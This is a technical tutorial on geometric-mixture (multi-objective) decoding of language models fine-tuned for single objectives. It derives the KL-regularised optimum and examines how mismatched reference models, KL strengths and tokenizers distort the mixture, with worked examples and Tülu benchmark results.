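# Mixing real single-objective aligned language models when the theory's assumptions fail

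## What geometric-mixture decoding assumes about its component models

Geometric-mixture decoding combines several language models as they generate text. Each model has been fine-tuned for a single objective, such as helpfulness, harmlessness or humour, and the user gives each one a weight. At every step, the method raises each model's next-token probabilities to the power of that model's weight, multiplies the results and picks the next token from the product. The user can change the trade-off between objectives by changing the weights, without further training.

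The main alternative to mixing is to train a new model on the weighted sum of the objectives. This gives a retrained baseline for judging a mixture, but each set of weights requires its own training run. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) developed a version of the mixture called multi-objective decoding (MOD) and proved that, under certain conditions, multiplying the models' probabilities gives the optimum that retraining aims for. The conditions concern how the component models were trained.

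### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response y to a prompt x gives the probability of the response as a whole:

π(y|x) = π(y_1|x) · π(y_2|x, y_1) · … · π(y_T|x, y_1, …, y_{T−1})

In reinforcement learning, a distribution over actions is called a policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treats a language model as a policy and scores its whole response. Each model in a mixture is a component policy π_i.

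Each objective is represented by a reward r_i(x, y), a number for how well response y to prompt x serves that objective. Nobody can write down a formula for helpfulness, so developers usually show people alternative responses, record which one they prefer and fit a reward model to the choices. They usually relate choices to rewards with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers y_1 to y_2 is σ(r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change it.

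Maximising reward on its own tends to go badly. The reward model is accurate only for text resembling what it learned from, and a policy that strays far enough will find strange responses with high scores. It may also collapse onto a few high-reward answers, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Training therefore starts from a checkpoint, the reference policy ρ_i, and charges a price for moving away from it. The reference is usually a model that has already learned from example answers through supervised fine-tuning. The objective for component i is then

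maximise over π:  E[r_i(x, y)] − β_i · KL(π ‖ ρ_i)

The expectation is over prompts and over responses sampled from π. The KL divergence is the average of log π(y|x) − log ρ_i(y|x) over those same responses. It is zero when the two policies agree, and its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. A larger KL strength β_i keeps the model closer to its reference.

### The exact optimum

This objective has a solution in closed form. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes through the algebra line by line, and the argument is short enough to give here. Write the KL term as an expectation, divide everything by β_i and flip the sign. The task is now to minimise

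E[log π(y|x) − log ρ_i(y|x) − r_i(x, y)/β_i]

Next, define a normalising constant for each prompt, summing over every possible response:

Z_i(x) = Σ_y ρ_i(y|x) · exp(r_i(x, y)/β_i)

Dividing ρ_i · exp(r_i/β_i) by Z_i(x) makes it sum to one, so it is a proper probability distribution. Call it π_i. For each prompt, the quantity to minimise is then KL(π ‖ π_i) − log Z_i(x). The second term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The optimum is therefore π_i itself:

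π_i(y|x) = ρ_i(y|x) · exp(r_i(x, y)/β_i) / Z_i(x)

The best policy is the reference with its probabilities reweighted by reward. If one response earns one more unit of reward than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by exp(1/β_i), which is about 7.4 when β_i is 0.5 and about 22,000 when β_i is 0.1. The policy depends only on the reward divided by β_i, so doubling both leaves it unchanged.

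Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward back:

r_i(x, y) = β_i · [log π_i(y|x) − log ρ_i(y|x)] + β_i · log Z_i(x)

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt, so for an exactly optimal policy the log-ratio equals the reward divided by β_i, up to a constant for each prompt. The whole case for mixing depends on this result, because it lets anyone with the trained model and its reference rank responses to a prompt by reward without the reward model.

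### How PPO and DPO try to reach it

The formula does not directly yield a usable model, because Z_i(x) is a sum over every possible response. Developers instead train a neural network to approximate π_i. The two standard methods are proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO).

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) tested PPO, a general reinforcement-learning algorithm, on simulated robots and Atari games, and Ziegler and colleagues applied it to language models. Training begins with a copy of the reference. The policy generates responses to a batch of prompts, and each response receives its reward minus β_i times its log-ratio, so the score includes the KL penalty. A learned value function predicts the reward to expect at each point in a response, and the advantage is the outcome minus that prediction. The update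 makes several passes over the batch, raising the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowering the rest. To keep these passes from overshooting, PPO clips the ratio between a token's new probability and its probability when the batch was generated, for example to the range 0.8 to 1.2, and a change beyond that range brings no further gain. The process then repeats with a new batch. Clipping limits only how far the policy moves in each round, while the β_i term penalizes its distance from the reference. Nothing in this process makes training stop at the optimum. On a test task with a known reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal reward by drawing many samples from the reference and reweighting them by exp(r/β). PPO was still well short of that estimate after two million responses, though longer training closed most of the gap.

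DPO drops both the sampling loop and the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues took the expression for the recovered reward and substituted it into the Bradley–Terry model. Since Z_i(x) is the same for both responses in a comparison, it cancels, and what remains is a loss that involves only the policy and its reference:

loss = −log σ(β_i · [log-ratio of the preferred response − log-ratio of the rejected response])

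Minimising this loss over a fixed dataset of comparisons is an ordinary classification problem, with the reference model frozen and β_i held constant. If people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and training recovers the right preference probability for every pair of responses, the result is exactly the optimum π_i for the reward behind those choices. Both are strong assumptions, and a finite dataset covers only a tiny share of the possible pairs.

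### Why the product of the models is the optimum

Suppose now that all the components share one reference ρ and one KL strength β, and that each is an exact optimum. The user supplies weights w_i that sum to one. The target objective is the weighted reward with the same penalty as before:

maximise over π:  E[Σ_i w_i · r_i(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ)

This has the same form as the single-objective problem, so the same closed form applies, with the weighted reward in place of r_i. Writing ∝ for "equal up to a constant for each prompt", and replacing each r_i/β by the log-ratio of component i, gives

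π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(Σ_i w_i · r_i(x, y)/β)
 ∝ ρ(y|x) · Π_i [π_i(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]^(w_i)
 = Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i)

The last step works because the exponents of ρ add up to 1 − Σ_i w_i, which is zero. The rewards, β and ρ have all dropped out, leaving a product of the component models, each raised to the power of its user weight.

For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, which are equally likely under the reference model, and β is 1. The first reward is 1 higher for A than for B, and the second is 2 higher for B than for A. The first component then gives A a probability of 0.73, and the second gives it 0.12. With equal weights, the combined reward is 0.5 higher for B, so a model trained on it directly would choose A with probability 0.38. Taking the square root of each component's probabilities, multiplying and renormalising also gives 0.38. Averaging the two probabilities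 instead gives 0.43, which is wrong.

Algebraically, the weights must sum to one but need not be positive. Shi and colleagues used pairs such as (2, −1) to push a mixture away from an objective.

The normalising constant is as hard to compute for the product as it was for a single model. Shi and colleagues avoid it by looking for one good response instead of a distribution to sample from. They prove that the response with the largest product is also the most probable response under the reference among all those whose weighted reward reaches some threshold. If another response had a higher reference probability and at least as much weighted reward, its product would be larger, contradicting the assumption that the first response had the largest. MOD as they present it therefore does not define a sampling policy, so they could not directly measure its KL divergence from the reference.

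### The MOD algorithm

Finding the single best response would still mean searching through all of them. MOD builds the response one token at a time, with beam search, which keeps a few promising partial responses in play:

1. Load the components, set the user weights, and choose a number of beams K and a maximum length. Start from the prompt and an empty response.
2. Run every component on the prompt and each partial response. Each model outputs a vector of logits, which are raw scores for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns them into log-probabilities.
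3. For each possible next token s, compute Σ_i w_i · log π_i(s|x, y_<t), where y_<t is the partial response so far, and add it to the score that the partial response already has.
4. Rank all the extended responses by score and keep the best K.
5. Set aside any response that has produced the end-of-sequence token or reached the maximum length, and continue with the others.
6. When none are left, return the finished response with the highest score.

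With K = 1, this is greedy search, which picks the token with the largest weighted sum at each step. Shi and colleagues used a single beam in their PPO and DPO experiments. Here one can sum the raw logits, because the difference between a model's logits and its log-probabilities is the same for every token at a given position. With more beams, that shortcut fails because the difference varies between partial responses, so their scores are comparable only when computed from log-probabilities. Shi and colleagues' published code sums log-probabilities.

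Multiplying token by token is itself only an approximation to multiplying over whole responses.

Generating each token requires a forward pass through every component model, and all the models have to be in memory together. Shi and colleagues reduce the memory load by spreading the models over several devices or by storing the components as low-rank adapters, which are small sets of parameters added to one shared model.

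### A checklist of assumptions

The derivation above used five facts about the components. Before mixing real models, it is worth going through them one at a time:

- Same reference policy. Otherwise the references do not cancel, and the mixture stays close to a blend of them instead of the one the user had in mind.
- Same KL strength. Otherwise each reward enters divided by its own β_i, and exponents equal to the user weights produce a trade-off the user did not ask for.
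- Same divergence, namely the reverse KL penalty above. Otherwise the product is the wrong formula; for models trained with forward KL, for instance, Shi and colleagues derive a weighted harmonic mean.
- Exact optimisation. Otherwise the log-ratio contains training error as well as reward, and the error goes into the product along with everything else.
- Shared tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Otherwise the models' probabilities refer to different tokens and there is nothing to multiply.

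A shared tokenizer is the only one of these assumptions whose violation a user is sure to notice, because the code will not run properly without it. In their comparison with other methods, Shi and colleagues list it as MOD's sole requirement. It is the only one needed to produce text, but their proof of optimality also depends on the other four assumptions. A mixture that violates those four still generates responses, with no sign that anything is wrong.

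Component models from different projects will often violate the first two assumptions, that they share a reference model and a value of β. When no fine-tuned reference was available for a dataset, Rafailov and colleagues made one by training on that dataset's preferred responses. Two DPO models trained this way on different datasets have different references, even if they started from the same pretrained model. Developers also tune β for each run. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024), the best value depended on the reward model. Overall performance fell sharply at low β with a 13-billion-parameter reward model, but much less with a 70-billion-parameter one. Within a single paper, Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts.

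Shi and colleagues did not always meet the theory's conditions themselves. In their dialogue experiment, they trained three components with PPO from a single fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, so the components at least shared a reference model. But in another experiment they mixed two 13-billion-parameter DPO models with a 7-billion-parameter coding model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Models of different sizes cannot have come from the same checkpoint, and the coding model was trained without an explicit reward or KL penalty. To apply the theory to it, they assume that supervised fine-tuning implicitly optimises some reward with a reverse KL penalty. This assumption is hard to check because any fine-tuned model satisfies it if the reward is defined as the log-ratio between that model and its reference. The mixture still did well on several benchmarks, so breaking the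 assumptions need not ruin a mixture, but the proof no longer establishes which trade-off the weights represent.

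## Mixing models trained from different reference checkpoints

The reference drops out of the product only when every component has the same one. To see what remains when the references differ, keep β equal for all components and substitute each one's closed form, π_i ∝ ρ_i · exp(r_i/β), into the geometric mixture:

Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i) ∝ [Π_i ρ_i(y|x)^(w_i)] · exp(Σ_i w_i · r_i(x, y)/β)

The exponential is the weighted reward that the user asked for. The bracket stands where the shared reference used to be. Once normalised, it is the implied reference of the mixture:

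ρ_w(y|x) = Π_i ρ_i(y|x)^(w_i) / F_w(x), where F_w(x) = Σ_y Π_i ρ_i(y|x)^(w_i)

The user weights appear in both factors, so moving weight from one component to another changes both the balance between the rewards and the base model, including its knowledge, style and tendencies.

### What the implied reference does on its own

Suppose fine-tuning had no effect, so each component is identical to its reference. A prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The first reference gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the second gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights, the products are √0.06 ≈ 0.245 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.245 for C. Dividing by their sum, 0.79, gives probabilities of about 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31.

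Both models gave B a probability of 0.3, and neither ranked it first. The mixture does rank it first, so greedy search would choose it. A geometric mean favors a response to which both models give moderate probability over one to which the first gives high probability and the second gives low. In this example, B ranks first whenever the first model's weight is between 0.39 and 0.61. If the user raises that weight to 0.75, the mixture becomes (0.46, 0.36, 0.19), and A overtakes B. The example contains no rewards, so A's rise can't be due to the first model's reward, though an observer might attribute it to that.

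The references of real models can differ greatly. Code Llama is a version of Llama 2 that Meta pretrained further on code. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested the 7-billion-parameter base models of both families in *Camels in a Changing Climate*. With ten attempts per problem, Code Llama solved 58.7% of a set of Python problems and Llama 2 solved 26.8%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Code Llama scored 33.8% and Llama 2 scored 41.8%. If one component started from Code Llama and another from Llama 2, raising the Code Llama component's weight would probably improve the mixture's code and weaken its general knowledge, even if neither component had learned anything from its reward.

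### Accepting the implied reference

A user can decide that this is fine. The plain mixture is still the exact optimum of an objective, though the objective has several references in it. Aminian, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models*, solved the problem of maximising a reward r with a penalty for distance from each of several references:

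maximise over π:  E[r(x, y)] − β · Σ_i α_i · KL(π ‖ ρ_i)

The coefficients α_i are positive and sum to one. Because of that sum, the log π terms in the separate divergences add up to a single log π, and the references combine inside one logarithm:

Σ_i α_i · KL(π ‖ ρ_i) = E[log π(y|x) − Σ_i α_i · log ρ_i(y|x)] = KL(π ‖ ρ_α) − log F_α(x)

Here ρ_α is the geometric mixture of the references with exponents α_i, and F_α is its normalising constant. The last term does not depend on π, so a penalty spread over several references acts like an ordinary penalty towards one. The familiar closed form then applies:

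π(y|x) ∝ [Π_i ρ_i(y|x)^(α_i)] · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Setting r to the weighted reward and each α_i to the user weight w_i gives back the plain mixture. Its objective can be regrouped by component as Σ_i w_i · (E[r_i] − β · KL(π ‖ ρ_i)), where the bracketed term is component i's training objective. The plain mixture therefore maximises the weighted average of the components' training objectives. This is a reasonable goal, but the user can no longer set the rewards and references separately. The result also requires every component to have the same β, since unequal values change the exponents.

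Since a KL divergence cannot be negative, the identity implies that no policy can have an average divergence from the references below −log F. This lower bound is 0.24 nats in the three-response example. It is zero when the references agree and grows as they differ more, so a value near zero means that using different references does little harm on that prompt.

Aminian and colleagues also asked how much preference data this kind of training needs. They consider a developer who fits a reward model to n comparisons and then computes the optimal policy for it. With probability at least 1 − δ, that policy falls short of the true optimum by no more than

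128 · e^(4R) · R² · C · log(N/δ) / (β · n)

The shortfall includes the KL penalty, and the bound on it shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For the expected reward alone, the guarantee is weaker and shrinks as 1/√n. The proof needs several conditions:

- Every reward is between zero and a maximum R.
- The reward model comes from a finite set of N candidates.
- The same underlying reward governs the comparisons for all the references.
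- No policy within a fixed KL divergence of ρ_α gives any response more than C times the probability that ρ_α gives it.

People's choices must also follow the Bradley–Terry model. In the algorithm that Aminian and colleagues describe, people compare responses from ρ_α itself.

The theorem's constants are large. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the factor in front of C · log(N/δ)/n is about 70,000, and with R = 5 it is above ten trillion. The theorem is therefore useful for the rate at which error falls, but little help in deciding how many comparisons a project should buy. It also covers only a single policy trained against the combined reference, not two DPO models that separate teams trained on separate datasets. Its guarantee about data therefore doesn't carry over to mixing, although the exact solution does.

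A more practical limit on accepting the implied reference is that any single reference can nearly rule out a response. Aminian and colleagues point out that a response has zero probability under ρ_α if any one reference gives it zero probability. Language models rarely give exact zeros, but very small probabilities have almost the same effect. At equal weights, a token with probability 0.5 under one reference and one in a million under the other gets a score of about 0.0007, far below the 0.01 for a token with probability 0.01 under both. Giving a reference a small weight reduces this effect, because one in a million raised to the power 0.1 is about 0.25.

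When the references produce very different kinds of text, an ordinary average may suit them better. In *Learning When to Think*, Lin, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained vision-language models to answer easy questions directly and to reason at length about hard ones. The short answers came from one reference model and the long reasoning from another, and each model assigned very low probability to the other's output. The training objective used the weighted average of their probabilities as its reference, so a response needed to be likely under only one of them. In the three-response example, averaging gives (0.35, 0.30, 0.35), which leaves B's probability unchanged. Multiplying the probabilities of finished component models can't produce this reference, so Lin and colleagues had to train a new model. They used a bank of responses that was 70% short and 30% long, reweighted to match an even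 split.

### Choosing the reference instead

The alternative is to pick one reference ρ_0 and remove the others. For an exact optimum, the ratio π_i/ρ_i contains only the reward, so the optimum for the weighted reward with a penalty towards ρ_0 is

π(y|x) ∝ ρ_0(y|x) · Π_i [π_i(y|x)/ρ_i(y|x)]^(w_i)

At each token, the decoder starts with the logits of ρ_0 and, for each component i, adds w_i times the difference between the component's logits and those of its own reference. In the three-response example, no component differs from its reference, so every ratio is one and the result is correctly ρ_0 whatever the weights. If all the components share ρ_0 as their reference, the formula reduces to the plain mixture. The weights no longer have to sum to one, because ρ_0 has an exponent of one whatever they are. Raising all the weights together has the same effect as lowering β.

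The correction takes more memory and computation. A plain mixture of k components runs k models for every token. If each component has its own reference and ρ_0 is yet another model, the corrected version runs 2k + 1 models, or seven for three components. Using one of the existing references as ρ_0 reduces this to 2k. If all the components share a reference but the user wants a different ρ_0, the total is k + 2, because the shared reference runs only once. Shi and colleagues give the formula for this last case as a way to steer a large model with little computation. The user tunes several small models from one small base, mixes them, and multiplies by the ratio of the large base's probabilities to the small one's.

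The user also needs the right reference for each component. Developers often publish a fine-tuned model without publishing or clearly identifying the exact checkpoint from before its last training stage. A neighbouring checkpoint will run without errors in its place, but the difference between it and the true reference then enters the mixture as if it were reward.

### Whether a log-ratio works on another model

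The corrected formula assumes that a log-ratio learned on one base model is also valid for another. Most of the evidence comes from using one component with a weight of one, where the formula is ρ_0 · π_1/ρ_1. In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) call this proxy-tuning. They tune a small model and add the change in its logits to the logits of an untuned large model. The same calculation is also known as emulated fine-tuning. If the small model's log-ratio is r/β, adding it to a large reference gives the policy that fine-tuning the large model on the reward r would ideally have produced. The derivation doesn't require ρ_0 and ρ_1 to be the same size, but it does assume that the small pair's log-ratio is still accurate on the text that the large model tends to write.

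Liu and colleagues applied the log-ratio between the 7B chat and base versions of Llama 2 to the 13B and 70B base models, a method called proxy-tuning. Averaged over five evaluations, it closed 91% of the gap between the base model and Meta's own chat model at 13B and 88% at 70B.

Results on individual tasks varied widely around these averages. At 70B, steering raised the win rate on open-ended instructions from 3.7% to 88.0%, close to the chat model's 90.4%, and cut the rate of toxic continuations from 67.4% to zero. It raised accuracy on grade-school maths problems from 9.6% to 32.0%, but the chat model scored 51.8%, so steering closed only about half of that gap. The steered model did better than the chat model on one measure, answering 92.3% of misleading questions truthfully, against 85.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that direct tuning can damage knowledge that the steered base model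 keeps.

The method worked less well on code. The tuned model was a 7B version of Code Llama specialised in Python, which solved 68.9% of the programming problems within ten attempts. Steering the 13B base model with the log-ratio between this model and Llama 2 7B raised its score from 33.7% to 65.7%, still slightly below the small coding model alone. At 70B, the steered model reached 70.7%, while the directly tuned model reached 89.2%. To explain this, Liu and colleagues rearrange the formula as π_1 · (ρ_0/ρ_1), the small tuned model multiplied by the ratio of the large base model to the small one. They hypothesise that more general pretraining adds little once a model has specialised.

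In these results, a log-ratio seems to transfer tone, refusals and answer formats well, but to transfer a skill less well when a larger model would have learned more from the same training than the small one did. Two model families are not enough to establish this pattern.

*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) later applied a log-ratio from one model family to another. It describes a way to convert next-token probabilities into next-byte probabilities, so that models with different tokenizers can be combined. In its proxy-tuning experiment, the log-ratio between the instruction-tuned and base versions of the 1B OLMo 2 model steered Llama 3.1 8B. The steered model consistently outperformed both the Llama base model and the small tuned model. This is encouraging for mixing components from different projects, but the experiment used only one pair of small models and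 one larger base model, with no second objective in the mixture.

Both the proxy-tuned and the mixed versions of the formula are fragile where ρ_i is close to zero, because they divide by it. Suppose a token has probability one in a million under ρ_i and one in a thousand under π_i. Both models are unlikely to produce the token, and neither probability is likely to be accurate, since the token rarely appeared in that context during training. But their ratio is 1,000. If ρ_0 gives the token a probability of 0.01 and the weight is one, its score before normalisation is 10, which can far exceed the scores of tokens that every model prefers. Errors in the components also enter the formula through this ratio.

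One safeguard is to exclude any token whose probability under ρ_0 is below some fraction of the top token's, but this can also block changes that the user wants. Liu and colleagues tuned a small model on maths problems whose solutions end with four hash signs and then the answer. When they used it to steer large models, more than 99.7% of the large models' solutions followed that format. Those tokens were extremely unlikely under the base models, so a strict cut-off on ρ_0 would have removed them. Applying the cut-off to π_i instead would keep the format and still exclude tokens that are implausible under the tuned model.

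### Tokenizers and chat templates

Proxy-tuning in its original form needs a shared vocabulary but not a shared model family. Even a nominally shared vocabulary should be checked, because developers sometimes add special tokens or pad the output layer, which makes the logit vectors differ in length. The check should also confirm that all the models use the same token to end a response. Otherwise, one model may raise the probability of an end token that another model doesn't use. Converting to bytes removes the need for a common vocabulary but requires a more complicated decoder.

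Chat templates, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's, cause less noticeable problems. According to the model card reproduced in AlphaNeural's *tulu 2 7b*, omitting the newline after the marker that opens the assistant's turn can affect quality quite a bit. The components of a mixture only have to share the response tokens, so each can receive the prompt in its own format. But a component and its reference should receive the same format, or their log-ratio will include the effect of the template as well as that of training.

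### The Tülu mixture

Shi and colleagues break the assumption of a shared reference most clearly in their experiment that mixes CodeTülu-2-7B, a coding model, with two 13B DPO models, one for safety and one for feedback quality. All three models belong to the Tülu family from the Allen Institute for AI.

The origins of two of the three models are clear. Ivison and colleagues made the coding model by fine-tuning Code Llama 7B on a general collection of instructions and answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on the same collection to get Tülu 2 13B, then trained it with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-generated preference judgements. Their scores for both models on reasoning, maths and toxicity match those Shi and colleagues list.

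The safety model is harder to trace. Shi and colleagues say it was trained on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* covers models of this kind, and the Allen Institute for AI's *Model Card for Tulu V2.5 DPO 13B* describes one trained on 60,000 comparisons from that dataset, starting from the Tülu 2 suite. The safety model probably also started from Tülu 2 13B, but it may not be either of the two DPO models trained on this data in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Those models average 46.0 and 47.6 on reasoning and maths, while the safety model averages 46.9.

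If so, the mixture has two references, one for the coding model and one for both DPO models. The table gives Shi and colleagues' results, with the weights in the order coding, safety, feedback. BBH is a set of difficult reasoning tasks, GSM is grade-school maths, ToxiGen is the percentage of toxic responses, and Codex@1 is the percentage of Python problems solved on the first attempt.

| Model or weights | Codex@1 | BBH | ToxiGen (lower is better) | GSM |
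|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeTülu-2-7B | 41.68 | 49.1 | 5 | 33 |
| Tülu-2-HH-13B (safety) | 26.2 | 48.3 | 0 | 45.5 |
| Tülu-2-Ultra-13B (feedback) | 27.4 | 49.4 | 1.1 | 49.5 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 21.95 | 55.74 | 0.01 | 48.5 |
| 0.57, 0.1, 0.33 | 35.37 | 55 | 0.63 | 49 |
| 0.75, 0.1, 0.15 | 45.12 | 52.96 | 0.58 | 44 |

With equal weights, the mixture is better at reasoning than any of its components but worse at coding than all of them. When the coding model gets three quarters of the weight, the mixture scores higher on coding than the coding model alone.

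The coding test has 164 problems. The equal mixture solved 36 of them, the safety model 43, and the mixture with the most coding weight 74. The standard error of a single score is between three and four percentage points, so the equal mixture's deficit against the safety model, the weakest component, could be chance. The best mixture's lead of 3.4 points over the coding model could be chance too. The rise from 36 to 74 as the coding weight increases is far too large to be chance, so the weights clearly affect the mixture's behavior.

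It is less clear what the mixing weights steer, because more weight on CodeTülu brings in more of both the reward it learned and its reference model, Code Llama, and the scores do not separate the two. Code Llama 7B already solved 58.7% of these problems within ten attempts before Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned it, and 68.9% afterwards. Much of what the user gets by raising the coding weight therefore probably comes from the reference model.

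Even so, the implied reference doesn't easily explain the low coding score at equal weights. Shi and colleagues also mixed the coding and safety models alone. Their table seems to list those two weights in swapped order, since otherwise the scores move towards the wrong model. If so, a mixture with only a quarter of its weight on the coding model solved 47 problems, 11 more than the three-model mixture with a third. If both DPO models came from Tülu 2 13B, the three-model mixture had more Code Llama in its implied reference and still did worse. The difference is small enough to be noise. If it is real, the cause may be similar to the case of response B above. When models give high probability to different ways of writing the same function, their product can be highest for a compromise that none of them would have written, and such a compromise can easily be incorrect code.

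The gain in reasoning is more consistent. All six mixtures, including the two-model ones, scored between 52.96 and 56.39 on BBH, while no component scored above 49.4. This gain is hard to attribute to the weighted rewards, because none of the three components was trained specifically for reasoning. Combining models with different training often cancels some of their individual mistakes, which may be enough to explain the gain. A simple control would be to mix the coding model with Tülu 2 13B, leaving out both DPO stages. If BBH still reached 55, the DPO rewards would explain little of the gain.

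The coding model differs from the other two in size, pretraining data, training method and reference checkpoint, so any of these differences could explain a given score. Ivison and colleagues also released a 13B version of the coding model, and using it would have removed the size difference. A retrained baseline would have shown whether the mixture came close to the trade-off specified by its weights.

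The correction's effect on this mixture depends heavily on the choice of reference. Suppose ρ_0 is Tülu 2 13B and both DPO models were trained from it. Because the weights sum to one, the formula then simplifies to the plain mixture with CodeTülu replaced by a proxy-tuned 13B coding model, ρ_0 · π_code/ρ_code. The decoder has to run five models with 53 billion parameters in total, instead of three with 33 billion.

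The user still has to choose ρ_code. CodeTülu was trained from Code Llama 7B, but dividing by that model cancels most of the coding ability and leaves mainly the effect of general instruction tuning. Dividing by Tülu 2 7B would keep the coding ability, because that model was trained on the same instruction data without the extra pretraining on code, and it solved only 36.9% of the problems within ten attempts. CodeTülu wasn't trained from Tülu 2 7B, so this ratio isn't the log-ratio of any actual training run, but it is closer to what a user who asks for "coding" probably means. Liu and colleagues' results suggest that such a ratio would transfer only partly, and in this case a user might do better to accept the implied reference and choose the weights by testing them.

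## Mixing models trained with different KL strengths or reward scales

Suppose now that all the components come from the same reference ρ, but their developers chose different values of β. Substituting each closed form into the plain mixture gives

Π_i π_i(y|x)^(w_i) ∝ ρ(y|x) · exp(Σ_i w_i · r_i(x, y)/β_i)

The reference is the right one, but each reward now has its own divisor. The result is still the optimum of a KL-regularised objective, though usually not the one the user meant. To find out which one it is, define

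1/β_eff = Σ_i w_i/β_i  and  v_i = β_eff · w_i/β_i

The v_i add up to one, and the exponential becomes exp(Σ_i v_i · r_i/β_eff). The plain mixture therefore maximises

E[Σ_i v_i · r_i(x, y)] − β_eff · KL(π ‖ ρ)

The user sets the nominal weights w_i, but the actual weights v_i are proportional to w_i/β_i. The mixture's KL strength, β_eff, is a weighted harmonic mean of the components' β_i, so it lies between the smallest and the largest.

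### How far the weights shift

If a helpfulness model is trained with β = 0.1 and a harmlessness model with β = 0.5, then with equal nominal weights, w_i/β_i is 5 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness. The actual weights are therefore 83% and 17%, and β_eff is 1/6, or about 0.167.

This can change which response is chosen. Suppose ρ gives responses A and B equal probability, A is better by 0.1 on the helpfulness reward, and B is better by 0.2 on the harmlessness reward. With equal weights, B's combined reward is higher by 0.05. The helpfulness model gives A a probability of 0.73, and the harmlessness model gives it 0.40. Their plain mixture gives A 0.57, so greedy search picks A, the response with the lower combined reward.

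The table shows what happens as the user moves weight between the two models.

| Nominal weight on helpfulness | Actual weight on helpfulness | β_eff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.13 |
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.11 |

The ratio between the actual weights is always five times the ratio between the nominal ones. Nominal weights from 0.06 to 0.38 produce actual weights from 25% to 75%, and changing the nominal weight within most of the remaining range makes little difference. The KL strength changes too, so a user who asks for more helpfulness also gets text that is further from the reference.

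A common way of evaluating mixtures can miss a mismatch in KL strengths. Shi and colleagues plot a mixture's rewards at eleven weightings, from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and compare the resulting curve with those of other methods. When the KL strengths differ, every point on such a curve is still an exact optimum for some weights and some β, so the curve can look good. The only sign of the mismatch is that the points bunch towards one end. The fault is mild in that the trade-offs are still efficient, although they don't correspond to the weightings they are labelled with.

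The fivefold gap in the example is not extreme. Ziegler and colleagues' two KL coefficients, 0.1 and 0.03, would turn equal weights into a 77/23 split if the two rewards were on the same scale.

### Correcting the exponents

The correction starts from the objective that the user wants, with weights w_i and a chosen KL strength β. Its optimum is ρ · exp(Σ_i w_i · r_i/β). For an exact optimum, r_i equals β_i times the log-ratio of component i, up to a constant for each prompt, so

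π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · Π_i [π_i(y|x)/ρ(y|x)]^(a_i) = ρ(y|x)^(1 − Σ_i a_i) · Π_i π_i(y|x)^(a_i), where a_i = w_i · β_i/β

*Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) derives this form for several rewards, with the reference's exponent equal to one minus the sum of the other exponents. It assumes that all the components have the same β. The factor β_i/β extends the formula to components with different β, and the same factor rescales a single model from one KL strength to another. A decoder implements the rule as a weighted sum of logits in which the reference has a weight of 1 − Σ_i a_i.

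The table below shows how the exponents for the helpfulness and harmlessness models depend on the target β at equal weights. The last column gives the probability of response A from the example above.

| Target β | Helpfulness exponent | Harmlessness exponent | Reference exponent | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 | 0.38 |
| 0.167 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0.43 |
| 0.3 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0 | 0.46 |
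| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.48 |

B is now more likely than A in every row, as it should be. The rows differ only in how far their probabilities are from the reference, which gave A and B equal chances.

The reference model drops out of the mixture at β = 0.3, as it does whenever β equals Σ_i w_i · β_i, the weighted average of the components' KL strengths. The user then multiplies each weight w_i by β_i, rescales the results to sum to one, and runs the plain mixture with these new weights. This requires no extra model and no change to the decoder's code.

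The drawback is that β still changes with the weights, from 0.1 when all the weight is on helpfulness to 0.5 when all of it is on harmlessness. A user who wants the same KL strength at every setting must also load the reference model and run k + 1 forward passes per token instead of k. If the components are low-rank adapters on top of the reference, this takes little extra memory, but the extra pass is still needed.

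The other drawback is the negative exponent on the reference, which appears whenever the target β is below the weighted average. The plain mixture's β_eff is a harmonic mean, which never exceeds the ordinary average, so a user who wants to keep that β_eff and correct only the weights will always need a negative exponent, as in the example with β = 0.167. This brings back the danger of dividing by a tiny probability. With exponents of 0.3 and 1.5 on the components and −0.8 on the reference, a token with probability one in a million under the reference and one in a thousand under both components scores 0.25 before normalisation, half as much as a token with probability 0.5 under all three models.

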